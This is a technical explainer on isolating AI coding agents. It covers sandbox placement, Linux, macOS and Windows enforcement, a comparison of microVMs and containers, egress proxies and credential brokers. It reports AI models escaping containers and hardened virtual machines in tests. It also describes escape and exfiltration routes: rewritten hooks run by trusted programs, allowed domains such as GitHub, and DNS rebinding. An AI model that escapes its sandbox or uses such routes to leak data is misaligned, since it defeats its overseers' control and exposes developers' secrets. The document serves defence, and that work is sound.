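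On Linux, the runtime fixes its list of protected project files when it starts, so the list does not cover a repository that the agent creates later. On a Mac, the runtime checks each write as it happens. A container with its own configuration folder, which the developer discards after the task, prevents most changes from carrying over to later tasks, but the developer then has to set up the harness again. Codex's example container keeps its configuration and command history between sessions, which is more convenient but also keeps unwanted changes.

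Claude Code does not require a container, so even if a company puts a development container in every repository, a developer can still start the agent directly on the laptop. Anthropic leaves it to the company to enforce use of the container through device management, whereas Claude Code can enforce the command sandbox through settings that an administrator controls.

### On a remote machine

On a remote machine, the agent works on a copy of the project. Unless someone connects the two machines, its commands cannot access the laptop's files or local services, including the private key, the other client's code and the Docker service. The shop's database also has to run remotely.

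Anthropic runs its cloud sessions in virtual machines it manages. By default, a network proxy allows connections only to listed destinations. Anthropic says that a second proxy keeps the developer's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and issues narrower credentials inside it for the repository. A compromised session could misuse those credentials, but it would not have the developer's token to use on other repositories.

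Codex's cloud version treats secrets differently. OpenAI divides each task into a setup phase, which can use the network to install the project's packages, and an agent phase, which is offline by default. The developer's configured secrets are present only during setup. This keeps them away from the agent, but any package that runs code during installation does so while the secrets are present. Removing the secrets also makes tests that need a real password for an outside service fail in the agent phase, so the shop would need a test account or an imitation of that service.

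Agents can also run remotely outside their maker's own cloud. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) describes a hosted version of Docker's microVMs that developers control with the same commands as the local version. Companies can also run Claude Code's cloud sessions on their own machines, but they are then responsible for isolation, outgoing connections and Git credentials. If a developer installs and logs in to the harness by hand on a server, the login is stored on that server, with the same risk as in a container.

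The project remains exposed in all three placements. Anthropic notes that isolation does not change what the harness sends to the model provider, so the shop's source code leaves the machine whenever the agent reads it. The agent can also write harmful code into the project, and the developer eventually brings that code back to the laptop.

### When a boundary around a process is too small

Other programs on the host read the files a sandboxed process writes, and some act on its requests. These programs run with their own permissions, so a sandboxed command can do things through them that it could not do directly.

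Many files in a project folder act as instructions to other programs. Editors read tasks and settings from them, Git reads its configuration, and the harness loads hooks and lists of MCP servers. Developers have long treated these files as part of the code because other developers wrote and reviewed them, but an agent with write access can change them in seconds. If the editor then acts on a changed setting, it does so with the developer's full rights, even though the agent wrote only inside the workspace. For this reason, OpenAI advises treating build scripts, package-manager hooks and shell startup files as sensitive.

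Programs inside the boundary can affect what is outside more directly through background services. A program often reaches such a service through a Unix socket, a local connection point that appears as a file, or through a network port on the same machine. Docker, for example, can start containers and give them access to the host's files. If the shop's tests can send requests to Docker, they can use it to write files that they aren't allowed to write themselves. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when a less trusted program can use its rights in this way.

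Researchers at Pillar Security tested both ideas on real products. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reported in July that agents in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity could cross their boundaries, almost always because a trusted program outside the boundary acted on something the agent had written. Pillar, which sells a product that monitors such handovers, lists its five findings in the first three products as fixed. Google accepted two findings in Antigravity as valid but lowered their severity because it considered them hard to exploit. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google did not patch those two.

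Google argued that the developer first has to trust a hostile repository or fall for a trick. That lowers the risk for someone who works only on private code, but developers often open unfamiliar repositories. Pillar has a commercial interest in the problem, but its general finding is credible because Anthropic and OpenAI warn about the same kinds of files and services in their documentation.

The first defence is to protect files that other programs execute, and the main difficulty is deciding which ones. The agent has to write code that somebody will run, so not every executable file can be off limits. A reasonable dividing line is whether a file runs without anyone choosing to run it. Git hooks, editor tasks that start automatically and the harness's own settings should be read-only. Ordinary source code and tests can stay writable if someone reviews the changes before running them outside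 the sandbox.

The lists in Claude Code and Codex name particular files inside an otherwise writable folder, so they can miss the configuration of a tool nobody thought of. A safer design for the shop makes the whole project read-only except for the folders with application code and tests. Codex's permission profiles allow such rules for individual subfolders. Some tasks will still require the agent to change a build script, and it then has to ask first, but these requests should be rare enough for the developer to read them properly. Cohen and colleagues also recommend recording which files the agent created, so that other tools can tell them apart from files the developer wrote.

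Helper programs should run under limits at least as tight as those on the agent's commands. Putting the whole harness inside one boundary does this for hooks and local MCP servers, but it gives every helper the same access. Separate sandboxes can restrict each helper to what it needs. The shop's issue-tracker server needs its own token and a connection to the tracker, but not the project folder. The formatting hook can work in the project folder without network access. Anthropic's runtime can also sandbox a single MCP server, so a developer who keeps Claude Code on the host can still limit the riskiest helpers.

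The developer should keep local sockets closed by default and open only the one that a task needs. Codex blocks Unix sockets and local network addresses unless a rule allows them. On Linux, Claude Code's command sandbox blocks Unix sockets only if the developer has installed an optional filter, so the developer should check for it before relying on the sandbox. On a Mac, Claude Code also blocks Apple Events, the messages one application uses to tell another to act. Allowing only a named socket is not enough protection when the service behind it has broad privileges. For example, giving the model access to a separate test database is safer than giving it access to the Docker service that runs the database.

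Applied to the shop, the three placements cover its components as follows.

| Component | Around each shell command | Around the whole harness | On a remote machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command | Inside | Inside | Inside, with no access to the laptop |
| File tool | Outside in Claude Code, where permission rules apply; under the sandbox's limits in Codex | Inside | Inside, working on the remote copy |
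| Hook | Outside in Claude Code, with the developer's full rights | Inside, but a changed hook may run later without limits | Inside, but a changed hook may return with the project |
| MCP server | Outside, unless the developer wraps it separately | Inside if the harness starts it there | Inside if it runs on that machine |
| Editor extension | Outside, reading files that the agent wrote | Outside, unless it runs in the same container or virtual machine | Outside on the laptop, reading the changes once the developer downloads them |
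| Background service | Outside, and reachable if a socket or local port is open | Outside on the host; a microVM can have its own | The laptop's services are out of reach; those on the remote machine may not be |

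## How the operating system enforces the boundary

In most sandboxes, the kernel refuses actions that would cross the boundary, wherever the developer draws it. To compare the ways of refusing them, suppose the shop's tests try to write a file into the other client's folder and to connect to a server on the internet. The policy forbids both, since it allows writing only in `shop` and allows no network access.

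The kernel normally blocks an action by returning an error from the system call, and the test keeps running. The test may then fail with a message such as "Permission denied", which the harness passes on to the model. A model that hasn't been told about the sandbox can mistake this for a fault in the login code and start editing that code.

### Linux

A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of a resource that the rest of the machine shares. A mount namespace gives the processes their own file tree, and a network namespace gives them their own network interfaces. Bubblewrap is a small program that creates namespaces and starts a command inside them. It begins with an empty file tree and adds only the folders that the harness specifies, each as read-only or writable.

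If the harness includes only `shop` and the system folders, the test cannot see the other client's folder, and the write fails with "No such file or directory". To allow broad reading, the harness can instead add the whole disk read-only and make `shop` writable, in which case the same write fails with "Read-only file system". A new network namespace has no route to the outside, so the connection fails with "Network is unreachable" whatever the address.

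Some Unix sockets appear as files in the file tree, so a test may still be able to use them without network access, even if bubblewrap has made their folder read-only. Claude Code therefore needs an extra filter to block these sockets on Linux.

That filter uses seccomp, a kernel feature that runs a short program at the start of every system call. The program checks the call's number and raw arguments, then allows the call, refuses it or ends the process. It can refuse every attempt to create a Unix socket or an internet socket, because the type of socket is a number among the arguments. It can't check file paths or server addresses, because the arguments contain only their location in the calling program's memory, which the filter can't read. Seccomp therefore can't distinguish a write in `shop` from a write in the other client's folder, or one server from another. It is useful for blocking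 whole kinds of operation, and OpenAI combines it with bubblewrap in Codex's default Linux sandbox.

Landlock, another kernel feature, does restrict access by file location. A process gives the kernel a list of folders and the actions it needs in each, then gives up those actions everywhere else. The write to the other client's folder fails with "Permission denied", although the folder may still be visible.

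Landlock's control of connections is coarser. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a paper on a sandbox built from Landlock and seccomp, describes how Landlock began with files and later added rules for TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic. These rules specify port numbers rather than servers, so a rule that allows port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, allows connections to any server that uses it. Landlock also doesn't cover UDP, which carries most lookups of internet addresses. Blocking all network access requires a network namespace or a seccomp filter as well.

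### macOS and Windows

Seatbelt is the sandbox framework built into macOS. The harness writes a profile, a list of rules about operations such as writing a file or opening an outgoing connection, and starts the command with Apple's `sandbox-exec`. The kernel then checks the command's operations against the profile. With a profile for the shop, both forbidden actions fail with "Operation not permitted". Seatbelt does not build a separate file tree, so the test can still read the other client's folder unless a rule forbids it.

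Windows had no ready equivalent when OpenAI built a sandbox for Codex there. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, describes the design as it stood in May 2026 and the Windows tools that OpenAI rejected:

- AppContainer suits applications that can list what they need in advance, which a coding agent can't.
- Windows Sandbox opens a separate, disposable desktop, whereas Codex has to work on the developer's actual project. Windows Home doesn't include it.
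- Integrity levels would have let Codex write in the workspace, but also any other program that Windows trusts as little as Codex.

Codex instead gives each command an extra identity. Windows gives every process a token that records whose rights it has, and every file has a list of the identities that may use it. Codex starts commands with a write-restricted token, so a write succeeds only if both the account running the command and at least one identity on a short list in the token have permission. Codex creates an identity called `sandbox-write` for that list and grants it access to the workspace. `sandbox-write` has no permission to write to the other client's folder, so the test's write fails. The list also contains Everyone, the Windows group for all users, so a folder that any user can write to may stay writable.

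Network access was harder to block because Windows Firewall can apply a rule to a user account but can't match the extra identity in a token. Codex therefore creates two local accounts, one for commands with network access and one for commands without, and blocks all outgoing traffic from the second. An administrator must approve this setup once. On machines where company policy forbids that, OpenAI offers an "unelevated" mode, which it describes as weaker.

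The file permissions also make the Windows sandbox slow to change. On a Mac, Codex only has to generate a new profile, but on Windows it may have to alter the permissions of a large project folder.

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents*, published on June 2, 2026, announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers, which let a developer specify what an agent may use and have Windows enforce it. One option confines a process within the user's own session, and GitHub's Copilot CLI, another coding agent, has adopted it. A second option runs the agent in a separate session under a different account, isolated from the user's desktop and clipboard. In June, microVMs were still planned.

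### How child processes inherit the limits

The command `pytest` may start a database, a browser and dozens of helper programs. A sandbox that covered only the first process would be almost useless, so child processes inherit the limits set by all these mechanisms. On Linux, a child process starts in its parent's namespaces and under its parent's seccomp and Landlock rules. It can add stricter rules but cannot remove inherited ones. Child processes also inherit Seatbelt profiles. On Windows, a child normally receives a copy of its parent's token, so it has the same account and the same short list of identities.

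On Linux, programs marked to run with their owner's rights could interfere with the boundary. Before an ordinary process can apply a seccomp or Landlock rule, it must therefore set a flag that prevents it and everything it starts from gaining rights this way.

Linux mostly checks permission when a process opens a file. If the test inherits a file that the harness left open, it can still use that file, even under a rule that would have stopped the test from opening it.

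A program that the Docker service starts at a test's request is Docker's child, so it inherits Docker's limits and not the test's.

### Why refusing by default is safer

OpenAI's first Windows prototype relied instead on a list of dangers to block. It needed no administrator rights, so it could not use the firewall. Wiesen explains that it tried to make the usual network tools fail by pointing web traffic at a dead address through environment variables, breaking Git's remote connections, and putting dummy versions of remote-login programs ahead of the real ones.

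This stopped many ordinary tools, but any program, malicious or not, could get through by ignoring the variables and opening its own connection. OpenAI considered this too weak and accepted the administrator prompt to use the firewall. The firewall rule blocks all traffic from the account, regardless of which program sends it.

A filter that blocks a list of dangerous system calls also goes out of date, because Linux gains new calls over time and the filter allows any that aren't on its list. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026), a comparison of five sandbox products, gives the example of `clone3`, a newer call for starting processes that some older filters did not cover.

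Omissions are also easier to notice in an allowlist than in a denylist. If an allowlist omits a folder that the compiler needs, the build breaks and the developer finds out within minutes, whereas nobody notices when a denylist omits a dangerous folder, because everything still works. Wang and Zheng had to give common build tools access to their temporary folders before the tools would run, but this small amount of setup is worth it to make omissions noticeable.

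A policy that refuses by default protects less as its list of exceptions grows. Docker's standard seccomp profile is an allowlist, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 361 system calls that it allows unconditionally. Claude Code and Codex allow almost all reads by default, so a developer who blocks individual credential files is relying on a denylist.

Tools differ in what they do when the enforcement mechanism is missing. Sandlock checks the Linux version when it starts and does not run if Landlock lacks a feature it needs. Claude Code, by default, continues without the sandbox.

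### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

Bubblewrap, seccomp, Landlock and Seatbelt all depend on the host's kernel to enforce their rules, and the confined program sends its system calls to that same kernel. A flaw in how the kernel handles an allowed call could let the program bypass all of them. Containers, gVisor and microVMs differ mainly in how much separates the program from the host's kernel.

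A container combines namespaces with the files the project needs, and usually adds a seccomp filter and limits on memory and processes. When the shop's tests open a file inside a container, the host's kernel opens it. On a Mac or Windows laptop, Docker Desktop runs its containers inside a Linux virtual machine, so they share the virtual machine's kernel instead of the laptop's.

gVisor, a sandbox from Google, places an ordinary program between the two. This program, called the Sentry, answers the tests' system calls itself, much as a kernel would, and makes a smaller set of calls to the host when it needs something. An attacker who took control of the Sentry would still face the seccomp filter around it. The cost is compatibility and speed. Some newer kernel features are missing, so software that depends on them fails, and build tools make many system calls that each take longer.

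The kernel inside a microVM is called the guest kernel. A hypervisor, software that runs virtual machines, uses processor features to keep the guest's memory separate from the host's. A companion program on the host imitates the few devices the guest needs, such as a disk and a network card. Firecracker, built by Amazon, is one such program.

| Type | What answers the tests' system calls | What must fail before the tests reach the host |
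|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | The host's kernel, or the program that sets up the container, or a setting that gives the container too much |
| gVisor | The Sentry | The Sentry, and then the host's kernel through the calls that the Sentry may make |
| MicroVM | The guest kernel | Usually the guest kernel, then either the hypervisor or the device program; after the device program, any limits around it |

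The guest kernel may add little protection in practice. In two of the microVM products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested, code ran as the guest's administrator by default, so it already had wide control inside the guest. The device program matters more because it runs on the host. If it has no filter of its own, an attacker who controls it gains the rights of the account that runs it.

None of these barriers restricts access that the developer has granted. If the developer shares the whole home folder with a microVM, tests running in the microVM can delete everything in that folder without escaping the microVM.

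Andronchik and Lokhmakov searched public vulnerability records for the two years to May 20, 2026. They found about 3,500 flaws in the Linux kernel and 11 in the programs that provide isolation in the five products. Many of the kernel flaws concern drivers and features that a test run never touches, so counting them all overstates the risk. But code in a container can reach far more of the kernel than code in the other types can. All four flaws found in runc, the program that starts most Docker containers, could have allowed some form of escape. gVisor had three flaws, none of which allowed an escape.

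### Five products on one Linux server

Andronchik and Lokhmakov installed five products on one Linux server and started each with its default settings. They ran a command that prints text and a heavier Python task, each 100 times, and recorded which system calls the isolating program made to the host. They also read that program's seccomp filter, if it had one.

A further test checked whether 14 kernel features, each linked to a known family of past security flaws, were reachable from inside each sandbox. A feature counted as reachable if a kernel responded to the request, which does not mean that anyone could exploit it.

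The engine named in brackets below is the program that provides the isolation. The product is everything built around it, including the choice of engine version. The last column shows how far each product lagged behind its engine's releases.

| Product | Type | System calls allowed by the filter | Different host calls observed, light and heavy task | Features reachable, of 14 | Delay in updating the engine |
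|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Separate program | 84 | 33 and 41 | 5 | 0 days |
| E2B (Firecracker) | MicroVM | 55 | 13 and 13 | 7 | 399 days if self-hosted; unknown in E2B's cloud |
| microsandbox (libkrun) | MicroVM | No filter | 22 and 25 | 11 | Updates every 1 to 3 months |
| Daytona (runc) | Container | No filter | 57 and 62 | 11 | Up to date through Docker |
| arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | MicroVM | Filter on 32 of 33 threads, size not measured | 5 and 8 | 12 | Over 471 days |

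In these tasks, all three microVM products made fewer kinds of host call than gVisor, and gVisor made fewer than the container. The filters limit which calls an attacker could make after taking control of the isolating program. Firecracker used 13 kinds of call, but its filter allowed 55.

The count of reachable features is harder to compare. In Daytona, a reachable feature belongs to the host's kernel. In a microVM, it normally belongs to the guest kernel, and exploiting a flaw there would still leave the attacker inside the virtual machine. Arrakis's score of 12 therefore does not make it weaker than Daytona, which scored 11. One of the 12 still deserves attention because arrakis, by default, lets ordinary programs in the guest use the interface for creating further virtual machines, which exposes more complicated code than the guest needs for running Python.

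The update delays are the best evidence that a stronger type of isolation does not guarantee a stronger product. Since February 2025, arrakis had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor, while the engine's developers published 12 newer releases. Two of them fixed serious flaws, including one fixed on May 14, 2026 that could allow an escape to the host. That fix was only about a week old when Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked, so any product might have missed it. But arrakis had no automatic way to adopt it, and had already missed the other fix for about three months.

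E2B's self-hosted version had a similar problem. Firecracker published a fix for a potential escape on April 7, but at least 44 days later, E2B's default Firecracker version still lacked it. E2B's customers cannot check which Firecracker version its cloud service runs.

Daytona received its fixes promptly because Docker supplies runc, but it starts its containers in Docker's privileged mode, which turns off the standard seccomp filter and several other protections. An operator can't restore them without changing Daytona's source code. Daytona's results therefore come from a container with many of its defences removed, whereas an ordinary Docker container would have had the 361-call filter.

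The filter limits what an attacker can do after breaking into Firecracker, but it does not remove mistakes from Firecracker's code. Firecracker had the shortest list of allowed calls, yet both of its recorded flaws in the two-year period crossed the boundary to the host. Nobody had demonstrated a complete takeover of the host with either flaw.

libkrun, microsandbox's engine, has no recorded flaws, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not count this in its favour. They found no academic study of libkrun and no public fuzzing, which is automated testing with large numbers of generated inputs. There may be no flaws, or nobody may have looked for them. Cloud Hypervisor is an example of how a flaw can be missed without adequate testing. It had fuzzing code for the component with the potential escape, but its routine checks compiled that code without running it, and someone found the flaw in a manual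 audit.

The best option in the table depends on which column matters most to the buyer. For the shop, gVisor best combines few reachable features, current updates and continuous public fuzzing, provided the tests run under it. A microVM product with automatic updates could well be safer, but none of the three tested had both prompt updates and a public testing record.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov attempted no attacks in their study, so their results concern exposure and history. They did not measure how well separate customers on one server are protected from each other, or whether a program can infer secrets from the processor's timing. They left network rules and the handling of credentials for a second part. Their comparison also omits bubblewrap, Seatbelt and the Windows sandbox, the tools most people use when they run a coding agent on a laptop. The delays they report are as of May 2026,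 and a single update to a product would change its row.

### Sandlock and the cost of a command sandbox

Containers and microVMs add a delay each time they start, and a coding agent may run dozens of commands a minute. Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock for such frequent commands. It runs on Linux without administrator rights, container images or namespaces.

Sandlock puts rules that it can settle before the command starts, such as which folders are writable, into Landlock and seccomp, and the kernel applies them without involving any other program. Other decisions depend on details that appear only while the command runs, such as the server it tries to connect to. For these, seccomp pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor, a separate program outside the sandbox.

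In the shop example, Landlock refuses the write to the other client's folder. If the policy allows connections to some servers but not others, the supervisor copies the address out of the test's memory, checks the copy and uses that copy to make the connection itself. If it checked the original and then let the kernel read it again, another part of the test program could change the address in between. This kind of error, called a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, has troubled sandboxes that inspect system calls for decades. Sandlock refuses any action it cannot check without such a gap.

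The supervisor can also tighten the rules during a run. An installation step may need the network while the tests that follow do not, so the harness can withdraw access when the test program starts. Another option is to capture all file changes in a separate layer so the developer can keep or discard them when the command ends.

Wang and Zheng measured the overhead on a Linux computer with a six-core processor and 8 GB of memory. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command that prints text. Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same command, or roughly a quarter of a second. At that rate, 50 short commands would take about 13 seconds longer in Docker. A harness can avoid most of Docker's delay by keeping one container open for the whole session, so the comparison matters mainly when each command needs a fresh sandbox.

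The static rules barely slowed a program once it was running. The database Redis handled 75,200 write requests a second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. In Docker, it reached about 76 percent of its unconfined speed. Network traffic that passes through the supervisor is slower. A short exchange of messages took 55 microseconds instead of 20, which hardly matters for an agent whose requests to a model take at least a tenth of a second.

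Python, Node, `make` and `pytest` all ran without changes once they had access to their temporary folders. Sandlock also passed ten checks of its own rules, such as refusing a write outside the permitted folder. These checks show that the rules work as intended, but Wang and Zheng chose the checks and wrote the software, so the results can't replace an outside team's attempts to break it.

Sandlock's isolation depends on the host's kernel, its own supervisor and the harness that embeds it. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from their threat model and recommend microVMs where hostile customers share a machine. Sandlock's memory and process limits are weaker than a container's because the supervisor counts requests instead of having the kernel enforce a ceiling. These limits are enough to stop a faulty test from filling the laptop's memory, but may not stop a program designed to get around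 the count.

### When a shared kernel is not enough

By April 2026, a frontier model had escaped at least once from every deliberately weakened container configuration in a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises using at least a hypervisor.

The NCSC published advice on August 20, 2026, after several incidents with AI agents, for organisations that give agents considerable autonomy. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace it. The NCSC warns that agents may themselves discover weaknesses in the controls around them. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes a scale for isolating computing work that runs from no isolation to dedicated hardware. The NCSC recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks that their settings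 still work.

Other guidance is less strict about virtual machines. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows*, written for development teams, points out that Docker, Seatbelt and bubblewrap all leave kernel flaws within an agent's reach. It strongly recommends full virtualisation but does not make it mandatory. NVIDIA also recommends separating the sandbox's kernel from the host's. UK AISI's own testing tools offer Docker for general use and virtual machines for high-risk evaluations.

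A command sandbox on an up-to-date kernel is a reasonable choice for a developer who supervises an agent on familiar code, provided the sandbox also blocks reads of the home folder. The most likely harms in that setting are a mistaken deletion or a package script that searches for keys, and neither requires a kernel flaw. A microVM is much easier to justify when the agent works unattended for hours, opens unfamiliar repositories, or uses a model that is good at finding security flaws.

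A hypervisor is a minimum, but OpenAI's strongest models have escaped from hardened virtual machines in the company's own tests. Anthropic reports that most of its engineering effort on agent security has gone into containment, which has also produced many of its most surprising failures. Whichever mechanism a team chooses, the team has to keep it updated and should try a forbidden write and a forbidden connection after each change to confirm that both still fail.

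## Network access and credentials

Tests running in a sandbox can leak a private key without escaping it if they can read the key and connect to arbitrary servers. The network rules and the choice of which credentials to leave inside the sandbox therefore matter as much as the barrier around the process.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Suppose the shop's tests can write only in `shop` but can connect anywhere. Under the default read rules of Claude Code and Codex, a malicious package could read the private key and send it away without writing a file. Blocking reads of the home folder protects the key, but the shop's code and test data remain readable. As Anthropic notes, any isolation that lets traffic out can leak whatever the agent can read.

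Network limits without file limits are not enough either. Claude Code has a setting that turns off the file limits and keeps the network limits. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command could then change shell startup files, programs that later commands run, or Claude Code's own settings, and so widen its own access on the next run. If one of the changed files later runs outside the sandbox, the network rules don't apply to it. Claude Code ignores this setting in a project's files, so an unfamiliar repository can't turn off the file limits.

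Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* combines file and network limits. Magpie is an open-source framework whose users handle unpublished reports of security flaws. Its settings for Claude Code block sandboxed commands from reading the home folder, but allow them to read the project folder, Git's configuration, tool caches and a few other places. Commands can connect only to listed domains. *Secure agent setup* says that these settings reduce but do not eliminate the risk to the project folder. Because that folder contains the unpublished reports, only the network rules prevent commands from sending them elsewhere.

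### How an egress proxy works

Codex's default of no network access is the simplest rule, but it stops the agent from downloading a package or calling a payment provider's test service. An egress proxy allows some connections and refuses the rest. When the shop's tests request a page from `pypi.org`, the main public registry for Python packages, the request goes through five steps:

1. The sandbox gives the tests no direct route to the internet. On Linux, Claude Code does this with an empty network namespace.
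2. The harness tells programs where to find the proxy. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Network Proxy*, describes how Codex starts a proxy on the developer's machine and puts its address in environment variables, which most network tools read.
3. The tests send their request through the one opening in the sandbox. In the Linux version described in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, that opening is a Unix socket connected to a proxy outside. The request names the server that the tests want to reach.
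4. The proxy compares the name with its rules. Claude Code can ask the developer about a domain that isn't on the list.
5. If the rules allow the name, the proxy opens the connection and passes data in both directions. If they don't, the connection fails, and Claude Code adds the refused name to the command's output so that the model doesn't mistake the refusal for a bug.

The first step removes the direct route, so programs can't bypass the other steps. A program that ignores the environment variables gets no connection, whereas in OpenAI's early Windows prototype it could still connect. Docker also blocks sandbox connections that don't use web protocols, which prevents most direct connections to outside databases.

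In Codex's workspace-write mode, network access and the proxy have separate switches, both off by default. Turning on only the proxy has no effect because the network stays off. A developer who turns on the network but forgets the proxy gives commands unrestricted access, with no domain rules.

### Domain rules and four sample requests

Once both switches are on, Codex's proxy refuses every outside destination until the developer adds a rule. OpenAI defines the rules as follows:

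- An exact name, such as `example.com`, matches only itself.
- One star, as in `*.example.com`, covers every subdomain (`api.example.com`, for instance) but leaves out the main name.
- Two stars, as in `**.example.com`, cover the main name as well as its subdomains.
- `*` on its own allows any public server that no other rule denies.
- A deny rule always overrides an allow rule.
- The proxy blocks the laptop's own addresses and those of private networks, unless the developer allows one exactly or turns this protection off. A wildcard doesn't count as an exact rule.

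Suppose the shop's payment provider uses `example.com`. The developer allows `pypi.org` and `*.example.com`, and denies `uploads.example.com`.

| The tests request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `pypi.org` | Allowed | It matches an exact rule |
| `example.com` | Refused | The wildcard covers only subdomains |
| `uploads.example.com` | Refused | The wildcard allows it, but the deny rule overrides the wildcard |
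| `test.example.com`, when the name leads to a machine on the office network | Refused | The name matches, but the address is private |

The fourth refusal protects the office network. Whoever controls a domain decides which addresses its names lead to, so without the address check, an allowed name could lead to an office server or a service on the laptop. If the tests need a local database, the developer can add an exact rule for `localhost`, the laptop's name for itself.

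Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* describes the network rules for Vercel Sandbox, a hosted service for running untrusted code. The rules can allow IP address ranges as well as domains, and an allowed range applies regardless of the domain rules. Allowing a range that covers the whole internet therefore makes the domain list ineffective, even though the list still appears in the settings.

### Why a domain list is weaker than it looks

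An allowed service can receive data as well as supply it. The Nx script uploaded stolen keys to GitHub, and Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that allowing `github.com` can let data out. TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, normally encrypts web traffic, so an ordinary proxy can identify the server a program contacts but not the repository or account it uses.

Ready-made lists of allowed domains are especially broad. The default list in Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* includes GitHub, its text-sharing service Gist, and every subdomain of `amazonaws.com`, where any Amazon customer can rent storage. The preset in OpenAI's *Agent internet access* includes `github.com` and `google.com`. Both lists contain what builds commonly need, and they stop a package from sending data to its author's own server, but they offer little protection against a program that uses one of the listed services. GitHub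 also limits its Copilot cloud agent with a firewall by default.

Codex's cloud version can also limit HTTP requests to the three methods meant for reading, GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. This stops ordinary uploads, but a read request can still carry data in its URL.

Allowing one domain name can also let a program reach other sites. Anthropic says that its proxy, by default, relies on the name the program supplies and does not inspect the encrypted connection. Large hosting providers serve many customers from the same machines, so a program can sometimes name an allowed site but connect to another customer's. Vercel says that many providers reject such mismatches but that its own firewall does not prevent them by default. It recommends allowing specific domain names whose servers host nothing else.

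A stricter proxy decrypts the traffic and checks the full request. Every program in the sandbox then has to trust the proxy's certificate, and some tools need extra configuration to do so. The proxy also has access to all the passwords and data in the traffic it decrypts, so the team has to protect it accordingly.

A domain name's address can also change between the check and the connection. Codex looks up each name first and refuses it if the lookup fails or returns a private address. If a second lookup returns a different address, the program may connect to a machine that the proxy never checked, a problem called DNS rebinding. OpenAI describes its check as best-effort and says that full protection would require connecting to the exact address checked. Sandlock's supervisor does this. OpenAI advises adding limits at a lower level of the network if an attacker may control the lookups.

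When a firewall allows only fixed IP addresses, the list goes out of date, and the firewall may then block the real service or allow a machine that now belongs to someone else. A program can also leak data through DNS lookups by putting it in the names it looks up. Vercel warns that a policy made only of address ranges leaves all DNS lookups open.

The filter itself may be flawed. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported in October that a filtering flaw in Vercel Sandbox could let agents send data outside approved networks, and that Vercel had told the researchers it needed time to find a patch.

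The domain rules don't cover all traffic. In Claude Code on a laptop, the list of allowed domains doesn't limit the built-in tool that fetches web pages. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, connectors to other applications send their traffic through Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* says that even with network access disabled, Claude Code can still contact the model service, and data may leave that way.

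A domain list is still worth using, because it stops careless mistakes and the simplest kinds of theft. But the developer should assume that a determined program could get data past it, and should keep valuable credentials out of the sandbox.

### Using a credential without holding it

Most keys for online services work for anyone who has a copy. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* notes that every program in a sandbox can read a key stored in its environment variables or files, and that a stolen copy may still work long after the sandbox has stopped. Claude Code has a setting that prevents sandboxed commands from reading chosen credential files and environment variables, but any test that needs those credentials will fail.

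A credential broker is a proxy that adds the real key outside the sandbox, so the test runs with only a placeholder. OpenAI's hosted containers and Docker Sandboxes both use one. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, Docker's broker checks whether a request matches a service declared in the agent's configuration. It then finds which header (a labelled field in the request) should carry the key, writes the key there, and forwards the request. Jiangren's *Claude Code Sandboxing* describes a similar "mask" option for Claude Code on a laptop.

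The broker has to decrypt a request before changing it, so it has the same certificate problems as any decrypting proxy. It also works only with protocols it can edit. For example, Vercel's broker can't add a password to a connection to PostgreSQL, a common database. If the shop used a hosted PostgreSQL database, the password would have to be inside the sandbox, so the safest choice would be a test database with invented customers.

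A broker prevents code in the sandbox from copying the key, but the code can still use the key through the broker. If the key allows deleting a repository, a hostile program could send a deletion request and the broker would authenticate it. The broker therefore needs rules about which actions it accepts, and these rules are easy to misread. In Vercel's firewall, a rule can limit the key to certain paths and methods, but requests that don't match still reach the service without the key. Blocking them requires another rule that rejects everything else.

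The broker must also check where it is sending the key. In November 2026, Docker fixed a flaw in which its broker recorded the destinations a developer had approved but didn't enforce them, according to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026).

### A git push in Claude Code on the web

Suppose the agent, working in one of Anthropic's cloud sessions, has fixed the failing login test and now has to push the change to GitHub. The developer's GitHub token is outside the virtual machine.

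1. The agent runs `git push`. Git contacts Anthropic's proxy and identifies itself with a limited credential made for this purpose.
2. The proxy verifies the credential and examines the push. It accepts only the session's current working branch, and it checks the destination repository.
3. If the checks succeed, the proxy attaches the developer's real token and forwards the push to GitHub.
4. GitHub applies the token's own permissions and any rules on the repository, as it would for a push from the laptop.

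If injected text causes the model to try to push to `main`, the branch that usually holds the official version of the code, the proxy blocks the push at the second step. A malicious package can still add data to a push that the proxy allows. If the repository is public, anyone could then read that data on the pushed branch.

The proxy also limits GitHub API access to repositories attached to the session. But Anthropic warns that a session can access any repository visible to the connected GitHub account, and advises teams to set firm limits in GitHub itself. For the shop's project, the developer could connect an account that has been added only to the shop's repository, since their main account may also have access to the other client's code.

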